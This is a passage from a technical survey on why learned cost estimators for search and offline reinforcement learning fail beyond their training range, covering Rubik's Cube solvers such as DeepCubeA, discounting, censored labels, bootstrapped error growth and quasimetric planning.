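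Having enough output classes does not help if the upper ones never appear in training. In *Node Classification and Search on the Rubik's Cube Graph with GNNs*, Barro (2025) gave a network one class for each distance from 0 to 26, enough for every position of the 3×3×3 cube. The training positions came from random walks of 7 moves, so none could belong to classes 8 to 26. The usual classification objective rewards moving probability away from classes that never occur, so the effective ceiling was 7. Barro tested only cubes scrambled with 5 to 7 moves, so the tests could not reveal this limit.

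Barro then lowered the estimates much further by multiplying the predicted class by a factor of at most 1/26, to preserve the guarantee of A*. A prediction of 26 therefore adds at most one move to a state's score, and a prediction of 7 adds at most 0.27, so the estimate had little influence on which state A* examined next. The search expanded 134 times as many states as a small version of DeepCubeA on the same tests. Barro attributes the long running time mainly to the network's calculations, but those cannot explain the larger number of states.

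*Search on the Replay Buffer* uses a last bin for every distance of $N$ steps or more. It does this because the true distance to an unreachable goal is infinite, which an ordinary network output cannot represent, and because restricting the output to a fixed range made the network hard to train.

The training target moves all probability up by one bin at each step:

$$(Q_0, Q_1, \ldots, Q_{N-1}, Q_N) \;\to\; (0,\ Q_0,\ \ldots,\ Q_{N-2},\ Q_{N-1} + Q_N).$$

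If the next state is 4 steps from the goal, the target for the current state puts all probability on 5. If the next state is already in the last bin, the target for the current state is the last bin too. The ideal output therefore plateaus by design. With $N = 20$, it puts probability 1 on the last bin whether the goal is 25 steps away, 200 steps away or unreachable.

The ceiling does little harm as long as nobody reads the last bin as a distance of exactly 20. The agent in *Search on the Replay Buffer* plans routes through familiar states and ignores any link with a predicted length of 3 or more, so it relies on estimates far below the ceiling. A program that used the average over the bins to limit how far an agent may travel would badly underestimate the distance to faraway goals.

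The bins come from C51, an algorithm Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017. It spreads 51 bins evenly over a range of values the developer fixes in advance, from −10 to 10 in the original Atari experiments. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, that range would put every goal 10 or more steps away in the lowest bin. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero also uses fixed bins for Atari games, but it first compresses the value to roughly its square root. This moves the limit much further out but makes distant values less precise. If a network predicts $\sqrt{d}$, an error of 1 in its output at $d = 100$ shifts the implied distance by about 20 steps.

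### How discounting hides distance

Discounting creates a ceiling even when the network can output any number. An agent that receives −1 per step and reaches the goal after $d$ steps has a value whose size is

$$|V| = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^{d-1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $\gamma$ and subtracting the result cancels every term except the first and the last. This leaves $(1-\gamma)|V| = 1 - \gamma^d$, so

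$$|V| = \frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

As $d$ grows, $\gamma^d$ shrinks towards zero and $|V|$ approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With this $\gamma$, $|V|$ is 99.34 for a goal 500 steps away and 99.996 for a goal 1,000 steps away, so doubling the distance changes the correct output by only 0.65.

Recovering the distance requires inverting the formula, which magnifies errors. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.5 in $|V|$ with $\gamma = 0.99$.

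| True distance | Exact size of the value | Implied distance if 0.5 too low | Implied distance if 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 63.40 | 98.7 | 101.4 |
| 300 | 95.10 | 290 | 311 |
| 500 | 99.34 | 444 | 642 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 | 526 | none |

An error of 0.5 in the value shifts the distance by about one step at 100 steps. At 500 steps, a value 0.5 too low shortens the distance by 56 steps, and a value 0.5 too high lengthens it by 142. Beyond about 527 steps, a value 0.5 too high exceeds 100, and the formula returns no distance.

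Exact discounted values still rank states correctly, because $|V|$ always increases with $d$. But a network with errors of half a unit can reverse the order of goals 500 and 1,000 steps away.

A discount factor closer to 1 raises the ceiling. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the limit is 1,000, and an error of 0.5 at 500 steps shifts the distance by less than one step. Assuming the same error somewhat favors the higher factor, because the network now has to predict a range ten times as wide. If its error also grows tenfold, to 5, the shift is about 8 steps, still far less than the 56 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. *Search on the Replay Buffer* uses no discounting, so only its last bin limits the distances it can represent.

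### Expensive cases missing from the data

Data collection can remove high costs before training. This probably happened when Ferber and colleagues left states unlabelled after a timeout. Statisticians call a case *truncated* if it is absent from the data and *censored* if it is included but its value is recorded only as exceeding some limit.

Suppose five states have the same features and true costs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the best single prediction is 30. A solver that gives up on any cost above 35 returns only the first three. Dropping the others lowers the average label to 20. Recording them as 35 gives 26, which is closer but still too low. For any limit $L$,

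$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid y \le L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\min(y, L)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[y].$$

Both shortcuts therefore cause underestimates, and the error grows with the proportion of high-cost cases. The error can affect even states well inside the training cost range if they share features with states the solver abandoned.

A real solver usually has a time limit, not a cost limit. It may quickly find a long plan for an easy problem and run out of time on a difficult problem with a short solution. A timeout therefore removes problems that are hard for that solver, so a developer cannot assume that every missing state has a high cost.

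Reinforcement learning has the same problem when an episode ends before the agent reaches its goal. In the indoor navigation experiments of *Search on the Replay Buffer*, training episodes stopped after 20 steps. Suppose the goal is still 50 steps away. A program that treats the timeout as an arrival sets the remaining cost after the next step to zero, so the current state gets a target of 1. *Search on the Replay Buffer* avoids this by setting the remaining cost to zero only when the agent reaches the goal. After a timeout, the target still includes the predicted cost from the next state.

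This corrects the label but does not add more experience of distant goals. In the same experiments, 80% of training goals were within 4 steps of the start, which improved the underlying agent but left less data for longer distances.

Douglas and Fraser-Taliente list three ways to estimate the average time to reach the goal when some searches run out of steps: leave those searches out, add an estimate of their remaining time, or assign them a fixed penalty. Leaving them out makes the average too low. A fixed penalty is the same for a search that nearly reached the goal and one that had no chance of reaching it. An estimate of the remaining time can distinguish the two, but its errors carry over into the average. They do not compare the three options experimentally.

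Leaving out unsolved cases can also distort a comparison between estimators. Chervov and colleagues tested 4×4×4 cube networks trained on 4, 8 and 16 billion positions on 20 scrambles, and averaged solution length over only the solved ones. At a beam width of $2^{16}$, the network trained on 8 billion positions had the shortest average solution, 60.2 moves, but it solved only 55% of the scrambles. The others solved 80% and 85%, with averages of 61.9 and 64.1 moves.

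On the 4×4×4 cube, the 8-billion network had slightly shorter solutions than the others when averaged over five beam widths, and the researchers chose that training size partly for this reason. But its lead came from the two narrower beams, where it left the most scrambles unsolved. At the three widest beams, where every network solved every scramble, its average solution was the longest each time. On the 3×3×3 cube, where no scrambles were missed, it did lead, by less than a tenth of a move. The differences are small and the choice may have done no harm, but the 4×4×4 averages do not support it.

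A *censored likelihood* uses an unsolved case without inventing a cost for it. The network predicts a probability distribution over costs, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{solved}} \log p(y_i \mid s_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{unsolved}} \log P(y > L_i \mid s_i).$$

Solved states contribute the probability of their label, and unsolved states contribute the probability that the cost exceeds the limit $L_i$. Suppose the distribution is normal with mean $h(s)$ and standard deviation 5, and a state is unsolved at a limit of 35. The penalty for that state is 3.8 if the network predicts 25, 0.7 if it predicts 35, and 0.02 if it predicts 45. Training therefore pushes low predictions up and barely changes high ones. If the state were instead labeled 35, training would pull a prediction of 45 back down.

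A last bin for "20 steps or more" applies the same idea to whole-number costs, because a state in that bin contributes only the probability that its cost is at least 20.

The method needs a valid lower limit on the cost, and not every timeout provides one. If A* runs out of time while using an admissible estimator, the lowest score in its queue is a proven lower limit on the true cost. A greedy planner's timeout gives no such limit, so treating it as a sign of high cost could make the estimate too high.

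Even with a valid limit, an unsolved state with a true cost of 36 contributes the same penalty as one with a true cost of 360. How far the prediction rises above the limit depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and on solved states with similar features. If every state of a given kind went unsolved, the penalty keeps falling as the prediction rises, and the data don't determine where the prediction should stop.

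## Errors that spread through bootstrapped training

Walk limits and timeouts restrict the labels before training begins. With bootstrapped targets, the estimator produces new labels as it learns, so an error in one state's estimate becomes part of the label for its neighbours. Errors can travel far this way, and those in the states furthest from the goal have the most steps over which to build up.

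### Correct values spread outward from the goal

If a problem is small enough, a table can store one value for each state. *Value iteration* starts with a guess for every state, then applies the bootstrapped update to the whole table in rounds. In each round, the update adds the step cost of moving to each neighbour to that neighbour's old value, and the lowest total becomes the state's new value. The goal's value stays at zero.

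Suppose every step costs 1 and every entry starts at zero. After $n$ rounds, a state with true cost $d$ has the value

$$h_n(s) = \min(d, n).$$

This holds at $n = 0$, when every entry is zero. A state at distance $d$ has a neighbour at distance $d-1$ and none closer, so its value after the next round is $1 + \min(d-1, n) = \min(d, n+1)$.

After 15 rounds, every state within 15 steps of the goal has the correct value, and every state further away has the value 15. A state 26 steps away therefore has an error of −11. The distant states form a plateau, which rises by one each round as the states in it nearest the goal reach their correct values. If every entry except the goal had started at 100, the states within 15 steps would still be correct after 15 rounds, but the others would have the value 115.

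Hadar and colleagues note that a table updated exactly like this will converge to the true costs, although it may need many rounds. A neural network has no such guarantee, because adjusting its weights changes the predictions for many states at once and it never matches its targets perfectly.

### DeepCubeA's training loop

DeepCubeA replaces the table with a network and trains on batches of random positions instead of the whole state space. It keeps two copies of the network, one that learns and a frozen one that supplies the targets. Agostinelli and colleagues give the following steps for each training iteration:

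1. Generate 10,000 positions. For each one, pick a number from 1 to 30 at random and make that many random turns from the solved cube.
2. Apply all 12 possible quarter turns to each position and run the frozen network on the results. If a result is the solved cube, count its cost as zero.
3. Set the position's target to 1 plus the lowest of the 12 values.
4. Adjust the learning network to reduce the mean squared gap between its predictions and the targets.

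Every 5,000 iterations, the program checks this mean squared gap, called the loss, and if it is below 0.05, replaces the frozen network with a copy of the learning network. Agostinelli and colleagues also tried replacing it at every iteration, but performance stopped improving after a while and sometimes became unstable. The full run took 1 million iterations, so the frozen network could change at most 200 times. Exact value iteration would need only 26 rounds to reach every position of the cube.

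A loss of 0.05 means that the network's predictions typically differ from the frozen network's targets by about 0.22 moves. Early in training, those targets may be far too low for distant positions, and a network that reproduces them still passes the check. The remaining errors can also add up. If every round left the predictions 0.22 moves too low, the error at 26 turns would reach almost 6 moves. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be a little more than 1 move.

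### Accuracy by scramble depth

During training, Agostinelli and colleagues tracked the network's average prediction for nine groups of cubes, scrambled between 1 and 30 times, and compared it with the average true cost from an exact solver. Greedy search with the network solved the lightly scrambled cubes first, much as correct values spread outward in value iteration. The predictions were less accurate for the harder groups but kept the groups in the right order. This is fairly weak evidence that the network ranks individual cubes correctly, because group averages can be in the right order even when many pairs of cubes are not.

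About a third of the network's predictions were too high when compared with the true costs for 100,000 cubes. This comparison shows how close the network came to being admissible, but not how far its other predictions fell below the true cost. The sample mixed cubes scrambled between 1 and 30 times, so the many easy cubes may hide larger errors on the hard ones.

The researchers then trained a network with the same architecture on exact costs from the solver. It was more accurate than DeepCubeA for cubes scrambled 20 or more times, so the architecture can represent better estimates for those cubes than bootstrapped training produced. Greedy search did worse with this network on cubes scrambled fewer than 20 times, and the researchers suspect that the network overestimated the costs of these cubes.

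DeepCubeA's weaker accuracy on hard cubes comes more from poor coverage of those positions in training than from the limit on scramble length. The longest training scrambles had 30 turns, four more than the cube's maximum distance from solved, so the limit excluded no position. However, there are only $12^5 = 248{,}832$ sequences of five turns, and each came up about 1,300 times among the 10 billion training examples, while a typical position 20 turns from solved never came up.

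Training probably included no positions at 24 turns. If long scrambles were equally likely to produce any position, the chance that even one of the roughly 150,000 positions at that distance appeared would be about 1 in 30,000. The experiment therefore combines thin coverage with a limited cost range, but only the thin coverage would have affected most of the heavily scrambled test cubes.

### Why the lowest estimate tends to be too low

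Suppose a state has three successors (the states one move away), each with a true cost of 30. The network's errors for them are +3, 0 and −3, so it predicts 33, 30 and 27. These errors average zero, but the update uses the lowest prediction and sets the target to $1 + 27 = 28$ instead of the correct value, 31.

This is *selection bias*: the minimum tends to pick a successor whose error is negative. For random predictions $X_1, \ldots, X_k$,

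$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i X_i\right] \;\le\; \min_i \mathbb{E}[X_i],$$

so even predictions that are correct on average can give targets that are too low.

The bias grows with the number of successors whose costs are close to the lowest. On Rubik's Cube, every quarter turn raises or lowers the distance to the solved position by one. Near the solved position, usually only one of the 12 turns leads closer. At 26 turns, the maximum distance, all 12 do. If the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 move, the target is on average about 0.3 moves too low with one closer successor and about 1.6 moves too low with 12.

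Real errors are not independent, since the same network produces all 12 predictions and neighbouring cubes share most of their stickers. If all three successors in the earlier example had an error of −3, the target would again be 28, but selection would not have contributed to the error.

Selection bias can accumulate with distance from the goal. If each update lowers the target by an average of $b$, and each state's error also includes the error of the state one step closer to the goal, the error at distance $d$ is $-bd$. With $b = 0.2$, the error is −1 at 5 steps and −5 at 25 steps. DeepCubeA's tendency not to overestimate fits this pattern, but incomplete training could also cause it.

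### The same error in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers call this bias *overestimation*, because their signs are reversed. They often train a function $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting,

$$\max_a Q(s,a) = -\min_a \left[\, 1 + h(T(s,a)) \,\right].$$

In the example above, the three actions have estimated values of −34, −31 and −28. The maximum, −28, is 3 too high, which is the same error as predicting a cost of 28 instead of 31.

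The problem is especially serious in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a standard algorithm on three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. One dataset came from very noisy exploration, one from another agent that was learning at the same time, and one from an expert. Each time, the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Even with expert data, the offline agent soon chose actions unlike the expert's because the network overestimated their value.

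The network may overestimate or underestimate the value of unfamiliar actions, but taking the maximum tends to select the overestimates. An agent that can still act will correct an overestimate by trying the action, which an offline agent cannot do. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore designed BCQ, an algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to those in the data.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which lowers the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Under mild conditions, its estimates are a lower bound on the value of the agent's current policy. Expressed as costs, they are an upper bound on the policy's cost, which is itself at least the true minimum cost. CQL therefore tends to overestimate costs. This is sensible for a robot that should avoid unfamiliar actions, but A* needs admissible estimates, which never exceed the true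 minimum cost.

*SMAC* (2026) still describes errors in value estimates as the main difficulty for offline methods. Most of these methods keep the agent close to the recorded actions, restrict which actions can be used in a training target, or lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline learning is harder than ordinary value learning because the maximum, besides selecting the most optimistic error, can select an action for which there is no data.

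DeepCubeA can generate every successor of a cube position, so none of its actions are missing, but a successor may lie beyond the training cost range. Suppose the training walks stop at 20 moves, and a position 20 moves from the goal has one successor at 19 and another at 21. The target is one move plus the lower of the network's predictions for the two successors. If the network predicts 19 for the nearer successor and 16 for the farther one, the target is 17 instead of 20. A prediction of 40 for the farther one would have left the target at 20. Underestimates from beyond the training range can therefore spread into it, while overestimates usually do not.

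### How errors grow with distance

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough data would make offline methods work on long tasks. They trained four standard methods on up to 1 billion recorded steps from simulated robots, 1,000 times the usual amount, and removed test goals that might require generalisation beyond the data. Every method failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

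To study the cause, they designed a task called *combination lock*, with $H$ states in a line and two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the true cost is the number of steps left.

Park and colleagues compared one-step targets with 64-step targets, which add up 64 recorded rewards before using a prediction. Both kinds of target lead to the same correct values, and the data covered the whole task. As $H$ increased from 256 to 4,096, performance fell faster with one-step targets, which also produced large value errors. At $H$ = 4,096, information from the goal has to pass through about 4,096 updates with one-step targets but only about 64 with 64-step targets.

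These experiments show that bootstrapped estimates can become unreliable for distant goals even within the training range. They don't test out-of-range states, since the data covers the full distance. Two of the four methods on the robot tasks don't use bootstrapped targets. One imitates the recorded actions and estimates no values. The other did much better than the rest on the largest maze, and Park and colleagues think this is partly because it doesn't accumulate errors.

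Bias can grow faster than in proportion to distance. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, warns that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every round made an inherited error 10% larger, for example, 25 rounds would make it almost 11 times as large. One source of bias is a target that the network cannot represent, and more data does not remove this bias.

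Several recent methods are designed to reduce the number of bootstrapped steps or check them against longer stretches of experience. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) divides a long task into subgoals and reports its largest gains on long-distance navigation. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the one-step targets but adds a penalty when estimates several steps apart are inconsistent.

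*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses long simulated runs, so that more of each target comes from predicted rewards and less from the value estimate at the end. This helps partly because of discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in the value estimate 100 steps ahead shrinks to 37% of its size in the target. Without discounting, a final estimate that is 5 moves too low makes the target 5 moves too low, however long the run is.

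### When the cost comes out too high

An exact update preserves the direction of an error that all states share. If $h_{\text{old}}(s) \le h^*(s)$ for every state, then

$$\min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + h_{\text{old}}(T(s,a)) \,\right] \;\le\; \min_a \left[\, c(s,a) + h^*(T(s,a)) \,\right] = h^*(s),$$

and the same argument works with the inequalities reversed. Value iteration that starts from zero therefore remains admissible in every round. A network trained on the same targets need not, because an imperfect fit can push some predictions above the true cost, and those predictions can then enter other states' targets.

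Taking the minimum over neighbours removes an overestimate only if another neighbour has a lower estimate. Hadar and colleagues give the example of a state three moves from the goal whose neighbours' lowest estimate is 5. Its target is $1 + 5 = 6$, twice the true cost. Such errors are common early in training if the initial predictions are high, and they disappear once correct values spread from the goal.

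Missing actions can also raise the estimated cost, because the minimum over some of the actions can never be lower than the minimum over all of them. An offline agent that considers only recorded actions is therefore protected from large underestimates, but it will overestimate the cost if the data lacks the best route.

Bettker and colleagues use a related update that keeps every label at or above the true cost. They start with the lengths of walks from the goal. Whenever a sampled state $s$ has a sampled successor $t$ that offers a shorter route, they lower its label:

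$$y(s) \leftarrow \min\{\, y(s),\ c(s,t) + y(t) \,\}.$$

This calculation uses no network predictions, so each label is still the cost of a real path. When a state is sampled more than once, they also give every sample the lowest of that state's labels. Across seven small planning tasks, the two steps together reduced the average label error from 33 to 11 moves for walks of up to 200 moves. With a walk limit fitted to each task, the error fell from 5.6 to 1.6 moves.

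### Which states to train on

Accurate labels are of little use if they all belong to the wrong states. Bettker and colleagues chose tasks small enough to list every state and calculate its true cost, then trained networks on 1% of the states. They compared four ways of sampling backwards from the goal. Breadth-first search collects the nearest states first, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can. The other two methods use random walks, one starting at the goal and the other at the edge of a small breadth-first search. The table shows how many states a greedy search expanded with each network, as a geometric mean over the seven tasks.

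| Sampling method | Average true cost of samples | States expanded, exact labels | States expanded, path-length labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 4.2 | 133 | 257 |
| Depth-first search | 11.5 | 40 | 177 |
| Random walks | 8.8 | 29 | 61 |
| Breadth-first search, then random walks | 9.1 | 28 | 56 |

The average true cost over all states was 12.2. Breadth-first search supplied mostly low-cost states, and networks trained on them with exact labels guided the search worse than networks trained on random walks with labels about five times too high. Depth-first search came closest to that average but still did worse than random walks, probably because a single long path passes through less varied states.

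Bettker and colleagues also halved the maximum length of the walks, which had been the greatest distance in the state space. The average number of expanded states rose from 48 to 99, and on a block-stacking task it rose from 43 to 1,280. This is fairly direct evidence that training without the states farthest from the goal harms search, although one of the seven tasks, Grid, improved from 122 to 95.

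Adding inaccurate labels can even help the search. The researchers replaced 20% of the samples with randomly generated states and labelled nearly all of them one higher than the highest existing label. The average prediction error over all states doubled, from 3.6 to 7.4 moves, but the number of expanded states fell from 39 to 30. When they gave the random states labels between 1 and 5 instead, the number of expanded states rose to more than 3,200.

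The high labels probably steer the search away from unfamiliar states and towards those where the network has learned good estimates, though Bettker and colleagues say this explanation needs further testing. The benefit carried over to larger tasks, where the share of problems solved rose from 63% to 73%. Too many random states were harmful, however. When they made up 70% of the samples, the search on the small tasks expanded slightly more states than it did with none.

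### Limits of single-step updates

Hadar and colleagues identify a second weakness in DeepCubeA's training, besides the fact that only the step cost in each target is exact. The training positions differ from those a search visits. A search prioritizes states with low predictions, so it repeatedly reaches states whose costs the network underestimates. Random scrambles may rarely produce these states, which leaves the errors uncorrected. Hadar and colleagues call areas of severe underestimation *depression regions*.

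One example is a position in the 35 puzzle, a 6×6 sliding-tile board, with most tiles in place and the rest close to their targets. Moving those into place still takes many steps because only tiles next to the gap can slide. A network trained with single-step updates predicted a cost of 3.1, while six networks trained with the researchers' methods predicted between 14.6 and 16.3. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but it makes 3.1 hard to believe. A high true cost doesn't explain the error, because a cost of about 15 is low for this puzzle, where DeepCubeA's solutions average about 125 moves.

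Hadar and colleagues instead run a short search of 10, 50 or 100 expansions from each sampled state and train on the states it finds. To label each state, they add the path cost to each state at the edge of the search to the predicted cost from there to the goal, and take the lowest total. In the earlier example of a state three moves from the goal, the search reaches the goal and gives the correct label of 3 instead of 6. More of each label is now exact, but the minimum is also taken over more predictions, which can increase selection bias. Hadar and colleagues warn that very long searches may introduce approximation errors.

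Another test combined the new training states with the old single-step labels to separate the effects of the two changes. On Rubik's Cube, the choice of training states mattered more than the better labels. When the search expanded one state at a time, the original method solved 68.8% of the test cubes within ten minutes and generated about 100 times as many states as the networks with new training states and old labels. Those networks also outperformed the networks with both changes, even though the networks with both changes predicted costs more accurately.

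This may explain why Agostinelli and colleagues gained so little from looking two moves ahead instead of one when they calculated DeepCubeA's training targets. Performance was about the same, and training took five times as long even with more processors. Looking further ahead improved the targets but did not change the random scrambles used for training.

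## When estimates hold beyond the training range

Some cost estimators remain useful on states outside their training range, usually because the developer built in an assumption about how high costs relate to low ones. One such assumption is that a long route is a chain of short ones. The estimates are good as long as the assumption holds.

### Networks built like the calculation

Suppose the input is a complete road map and the task is to predict the cost of the cheapest route between two places. The Bellman-Ford algorithm computes this in rounds. Let $d_k(u)$ be the cost of the cheapest route from the start to $u$ that uses at most $k$ roads, and let $w(v,u)$ be the cost of the road from $v$ to $u$. Then

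$$d_k(u) = \min_v \left[\, d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u) \,\right],$$

where $v$ ranges over the neighbours of $u$ and $u$ itself, with $w(u,u) = 0$.

A graph neural network also works in rounds. It stores a few numbers for every place and updates them by applying a small feedforward network to each place and its neighbours, then combining the results. Xu and colleagues compared networks that combine the results by adding them with networks that take their minimum. When the minimum is built in, the feedforward network only has to learn the sum $d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)$, which is linear, and ReLU networks can extend a linear function correctly beyond the training range. When the results are added, the feedforward network has to help imitate the minimum, which is not linear, so extending it in a straight line will usually give wrong values.

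The networks trained on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 places and road costs between 1 and 5, and were then tested on graphs with 50 to 70 places and road costs of up to 10. Networks that used a minimum did better on the test graphs. Using a minimum mattered less on graphs like those in training.

This is good evidence for larger maps and higher-cost roads, but not for longer routes. The networks ran for three rounds, and the researchers only used pairs of places that three rounds could connect. This limited route costs to 15 in training and 30 in testing. Many test costs were probably still below 15, because a well-connected map usually offers a route that avoids the higher-cost roads. Xu and colleagues don't report the errors for out-of-range pairs separately.

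Information moves one road per round, so a goal ten roads away needs ten rounds. These networks learned separate weights for each of their three rounds, so they could not run a fourth. A network that reused the same weights could run more rounds, but any error in its sum would recur in each one.

Accuracy also depended on the training graphs. Errors were high when these were very sparse or very dense, probably because the networks learned a shortcut that works only on such graphs. For shortest paths, the explanation as a whole is a hypothesis supported by experiments. Xu and colleagues proved a version of it only for a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph.

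### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

A map fits into a network's input, but the graph of all Rubik's Cube positions does not. An estimator $h(s,g)$ that takes a state and a goal can use a different kind of structure. Since travelling through a waypoint $w$ is one way to get from $s$ to $g$, true costs satisfy the *triangle inequality*

$$h^*(s,g) \;\le\; h^*(s,w) + h^*(w,g).$$

A *quasimetric* is a function that satisfies this inequality, is zero from any state to itself, and is positive between different states. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can differ by direction, just as walking up a hill can take longer than walking down. Some network architectures always compute a quasimetric, whatever their weights.

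Myers and colleagues use this to show how an agent trained on nearby goals could reach distant ones. They call an agent *planning invariant* if it chooses the same action whether it is told to reach the final goal or a suitable waypoint. Suppose such an agent follows a quasimetric in a deterministic world, and acts optimally for every pair of states closer than some distance $c$. For a goal less than $2c$ away, there is a waypoint less than $c$ from both the agent and the goal. The agent already acts optimally towards the waypoint, and planning invariance means it takes the same action towards the goal. It therefore acts optimally for goals up to $2c$ away, and repeating the argument extends this to $4c$, $8c$ and so on.

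The agent must succeed on short trips everywhere, including in every region that a long trip might cross. Planning invariance is not enough on its own. An agent that acts at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it often fails to reach even nearby goals.

The triangle inequality does less for the cost estimate itself. Take places numbered 0 to 100 along a straight road, and define

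$$d(s,g) = \min(|s-g|,\, 10).$$

An estimator that returns the true distance up to 10 steps, and 10 for anything farther, is a quasimetric, but it gives the same estimate for goals 50 and 90 steps away. The doubling argument fails for this estimator because it requires a waypoint where the estimates for the two legs add up to exactly the estimate for the whole trip. For a goal 50 steps away, the two estimates add up to more than 10 at any stop along the way.

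A quasimetric that is exact on short trips is admissible on long ones, meaning it never overestimates their cost. A cheapest route consists of short legs, and by the triangle inequality the estimate for the whole route cannot exceed the sum of the estimates for its legs, which is the true cost. The estimate may still be far too low.

In a small navigation task, Myers and colleagues stored the measured travel time between each pair of states in a table. They then repeatedly replaced each entry with the lowest total travel time through any waypoint, until no entry changed. An agent that followed the corrected table reached distant goals almost as reliably as near ones. This correction can only lower entries, so it works for those that start too high but would not change the plateau in the road example.

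The results were less complete with neural networks. Myers and colleagues measured $\eta$, the fraction of an agent's success rate that remains when the distance to the goal doubles. It was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for networks that represent states and goals as points and measure the straight-line distance between them. If $\eta$ stays constant, an agent whose goal is eight times as far away keeps 51% of its original success rate with the quasimetric network and 12.5% with the straight-line networks.

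Myers and colleagues also define an agent's "reach" as its total success over all distances. Reach is infinite whenever $\eta$ is at least 0.5, because each doubling of distance adds a stretch twice as long as the last while success falls by no more than half. An agent with infinite reach can still fail often at long distances. At $\eta = 0.8$, only 26% of the original success rate remains at 64 times the distance.

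A simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away was then tested on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the network architecture affected how well it did, and no combination generalised perfectly. A quasimetric network again kept more of its success than a standard one in tests at up to 50 metres, in a maze and with a simulated humanoid.

These tests all measure how often the agent reaches its goal, so they provide little information about whether the estimates are too high or too low, or by how much. The closest thing to a test of the estimates themselves is a comparison of Bellman residuals between two architectures. The architecture that generalized better to distant goals also had the lower residual throughout training, although neither was trained to minimize it.

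Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) report a seemingly opposite effect in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. They studied *policies*, which choose actions directly, rather than cost estimates. At test time, a perfect planner gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so only the distance of the training goals varied. Policies trained to imitate recorded actions became much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training goals were further away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

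One proposed explanation is that a distant goal narrows down the next action very little. A robot can put three objects in place in six different orders and reach the same final arrangement, so a recording that ends there could have begun with any of the three. A policy trained on many such examples learns to rely more on the current state and less on the goal. Some policies still did well when training mixed distant goals with many near ones, so distance is not the whole explanation. Adding unrelated goals to the training data hurt every method.

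The two results are compatible, and both favour training on near goals. Myers and colleagues trained on near goals and tested on distant ones, while Zhou and colleagues trained on distant goals and found that performance on near ones got worse.

This affects cost estimators indirectly, because a recorded 80-step trip is informative about cost even if its first action was arbitrary. But Zhou and colleagues also point to discounting, which makes it hard to tell a good action from a bad one when the goal is far away.

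### Adding up short estimates

If an estimator is reliable only over short distances, a program can use only its short-distance estimates and combine them with a search. *Search on the Replay Buffer* does this with observations an agent has stored from earlier experience. Each observation becomes a point in a graph. The estimator predicts the distance between each pair of points, and the program links them only if the prediction is below a cutoff. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path in a graph, then returns a sequence of waypoints, and the agent heads for the next one.

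With a cutoff of 3 steps, a route of 20 steps has at least seven links. Each link stays within the training range, but their total can go far beyond it, so the total has no ceiling like the one set by the last distance bin. If every link is estimated 10% too short, goals 100 and 200 steps away get estimates of 90 and 180, which are still in the right order.

Errors that affect only a few links are more dangerous. If the estimator wrongly judges two distant states to be close together, the shortest path will probably run through the false link, as if the agent could jump between them. The researchers call such links *wormholes*. With 1,000 stored observations there are almost a million ordered pairs, so even one mistake in 10,000 would create about 100 wormholes. Dijkstra's algorithm picks the path with the lowest total estimated cost, so it favours these links, much as taking the minimum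 in a bootstrapped target favours the most optimistic neighbour.

*Search on the Replay Buffer* uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, to reduce wormholes. The program combines the networks' predictions, so a wormhole that only one network predicts is less likely to remain. Taking the highest prediction worked about as well as averaging them. The ensemble raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

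The main test used camera images from a simulated house. The agent reached about 90% of goals at distances from 2 to 20 steps, while every other method's success rate fell quickly with distance. Each attempt allowed 100 steps, five times the longest distance, so the result does not show that the agent's routes were short. Because training episodes also ran for up to 20 steps, this was mainly a test of distances that were rare in training. Stronger evidence comes from two simple two-dimensional worlds, where the agent's success rate dropped little even for goals more than 100 steps away. The same policy without the graph failed on distant goals.

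The method depends on finding good links where the agent has to travel. After training in 100 houses, the agent received 1,000 random observations from each of 22 new ones. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away but only 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without search, it reached below 20% of the nearer goals and near zero of the farther ones. Inputs from new houses differ from those in training, and a longer route has more chances to include a bad link.

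Chaining short estimates through stored observations can also make the total too high, even when every link is exact. The total is then the cost of a real route, but that route may be a detour because nobody recorded the states along the lowest-cost one. A quasimetric that is exact on short trips, by contrast, can only underestimate.

A *local heuristic* needs no stored route. It uses learning only for a small region around the current state, and a simple formula $h_0$ for the rest of the way:

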